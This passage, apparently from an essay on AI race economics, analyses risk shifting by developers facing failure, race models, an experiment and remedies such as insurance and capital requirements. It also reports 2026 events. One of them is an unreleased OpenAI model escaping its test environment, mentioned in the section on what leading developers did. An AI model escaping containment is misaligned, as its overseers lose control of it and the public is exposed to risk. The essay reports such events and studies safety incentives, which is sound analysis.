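| Enmity | Leader's lead | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% | 20% |
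| 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 22% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 44% | 4% |

The laggard is willing to cut safety until winning would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win. As enmity approaches 1, being beaten becomes nearly as bad for the laggard as a disaster, so it will take almost any risk. The laggard still loses in this version of the model, but the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

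Emery-Xu and colleagues also allow for luck, so a less capable competitor sometimes wins. Cutting safety then gives a smaller advantage, and both sides usually choose to be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, finds that a laggard gambles by cutting safety when hostility is high and the leader is not far ahead. A much weaker laggard does not gamble unless it catches up, perhaps because gambling would help it as little as it would help the president in a final term.

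Researchers have more recently modelled the number and speed of competitors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts the firms towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms may race forever if the risk of a shared disaster is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

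The competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' model can lose the race but can't go bankrupt. A leader that cuts safety because a rival is close is responding to ordinary competition. To show desperation, a developer would have to accept worse odds as its own failure became more likely, even though its rivals were getting no closer.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes close to testing this. In the experiment, 338 participants played two-player races in which a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

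Neither of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance was supported. Participants made about as many unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third if both players had just chosen safely. But this result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first move. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that being behind lowered the odds of an unsafe choice.

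The rules also made unsafe choices less risky for a player who was losing, because only players who won or tied could suffer the setback. The opponent's last move predicted unsafe choices more reliably than the player's position did. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one, which looks more like ordinary competition than desperation.

### What leading developers did in 2026

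*How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as racing towards stock market listings while admitting that they could lose control of their systems. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that competitive pressure led Anthropic in February 2026 to weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable.

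If Voss is right about the motive, this is evidence that competition can weaken a commitment, but not that Anthropic feared failure. Voss also reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company at around the same time for refusing to allow the use of its technology in autonomous weapons. A firm desperate for revenue would have had good reason to allow it.

Several later decisions were more cautious. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that in September the heads of both companies called for slower development and OpenAI delayed its listing. Researchers told Huo that the leading companies were still too focused on racing.

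Shares in AI companies then fell sharply. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. If falling share prices made developers gamble, we would expect those in the most trouble to shorten their safety tests or release models earlier.

Anthropic chose caution over larger risks, but it was hardly facing commercial failure. It listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. Eleven days later it announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

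A company with that much money and a valuable future resembles the Texas thrifts that were cautious. Its caution fits the theory of risk shifting, but is weak evidence of what a developer with a few months of cash left would do. A better test would compare how financially strong and weak developers changed their safety work after the same fall in share prices.

A study would also need to distinguish developers with heavy debts from those that had raised money mainly by selling shares. Debt that falls due soon puts a developer under pressure to earn money quickly, but it also lets lenders intervene early, as they seem to have done in the oil and gas industry. A developer without debt can't shift losses onto lenders, though it can still shift them onto the public.

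### Who would lose what

Many investors own shares in other companies and can afford to lose their whole stake in one. *Negatively Skewed Bets and Fraud* points out that a risky even bet is attractive only to owners with most of their wealth elsewhere. Other owners do better with a bet that usually pays a little and occasionally loses a lot. Skipping a safety test can be a bet of this kind, since it usually saves time and rarely causes a disaster. It is not a long shot, and it could tempt a financially healthy developer as well as a failing one.

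Hired managers may be more cautious than the owners want. Jensen and Meckling note that managers have reason to avoid bankruptcy if they would lose a well-paid job or if their firm-specific skills would become worthless. But a manager whose job is already in danger may be less cautious. Gan cites research suggesting that bad managers sometimes take excessive risks to convince shareholders that they are good ones, particularly when the whole industry is doing badly.

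Founders can protect themselves from removal by keeping control of the votes. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (Fortune, 2026), which describes the company's October filing, a single share held through a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A separate trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock.

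Public shareholders who dislike a delay therefore can't vote the founders out over it, which gives the founders more reason to be cautious. The trustees also have no shares of their own whose value they might gamble to recover. But the arrangement can't save the founders if the company runs out of money, and it stops shareholders from removing founders who take too much risk. Secure founders may still take such risks, since secure national leaders started more crises than insecure ones.

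Staff can often move to another employer, so they may prefer leaving to gambling. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026. If the most worried people leave first, a company could have fewer people who would object to a risky decision.

### Making caution worth more to a failing developer

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would discourage risks while they can afford to pay, but it would do little once they are nearly bankrupt. A court could order the firm in the first example to pay 500, but the firm would have only 20. The law could make shareholders personally liable for the rest. Jensen and Meckling point out that shareholders would then have to keep track of one another's wealth, and doing so could cost more than creditors charge for accepting limited liability.

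Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay before any harm occurred. If skipping a test saved it 10 but added a 1% chance of causing 5,000 in damage, an insurer that knew this would raise the premium by about 50. *Risk shifting in pension investment* found evidence of risk shifting at distressed companies whose pension funds were badly short of money. It found less risk shifting in Britain, where insurance premiums reflect risk. An AI insurer would have to understand the developer's systems well enough to set the right premium, and have enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

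A capital requirement makes owners keep more of their own money at stake. If the firm with assets of 80 owed only 20, its owners would keep 60 by being cautious but expect only 36 from the gamble. In this example, they prefer caution whenever the debt is below 50.

Regulators have to enforce such a rule before the capital is gone, and a developer that spends its investors' money quickly on computing power could fall below the requirement within months. In the 1980s, regulators relaxed capital requirements when thrifts got into trouble, which was when the requirements mattered most. More capital also did not always mean less risk. Sharma found that after 1989, shareholder-owned thrifts with more capital increased their risky lending more than those with less.

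An orderly sale can give owners a safe exit. In the first example, creditors expect 80 if the firm is cautious but only 36 if it gambles. They could pay the owners 25 to hand over the firm and still expect 55, while the owners would get more than the 20 they expect from gambling. Control has to change hands when the owners are paid, because otherwise they could take the money and gamble anyway.

Creditors will pay to buy out the owners only if the gamble threatens the creditors' own money. If most of the harm would fall on the public, the government might have to pay instead, and owners who expected a buyout would have less reason to avoid trouble. Sharma cites a theory that rescues encourage caution if they go to firms hurt by an industry-wide shock, while badly managed firms have to close. During the thrift crisis, the government often rescued both kinds of firm.

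A merger with a rival would also reduce the number of competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually makes a race safer. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. If μ, the highest possible capability, is 1, going from five teams to two lowers the risk of disaster from 72% to 56%. But if μ is 6, the same change raises the risk from 0.5% to 2.1%, because the best of two teams is more likely to be weak than the best of five.

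Fewer competitors should also mean higher future profits, and the prospect of higher profits made the Texas thrifts more careful. But a merged developer might be so large that the government would feel obliged to rescue it, so its owners would have less to fear from a failed gamble.
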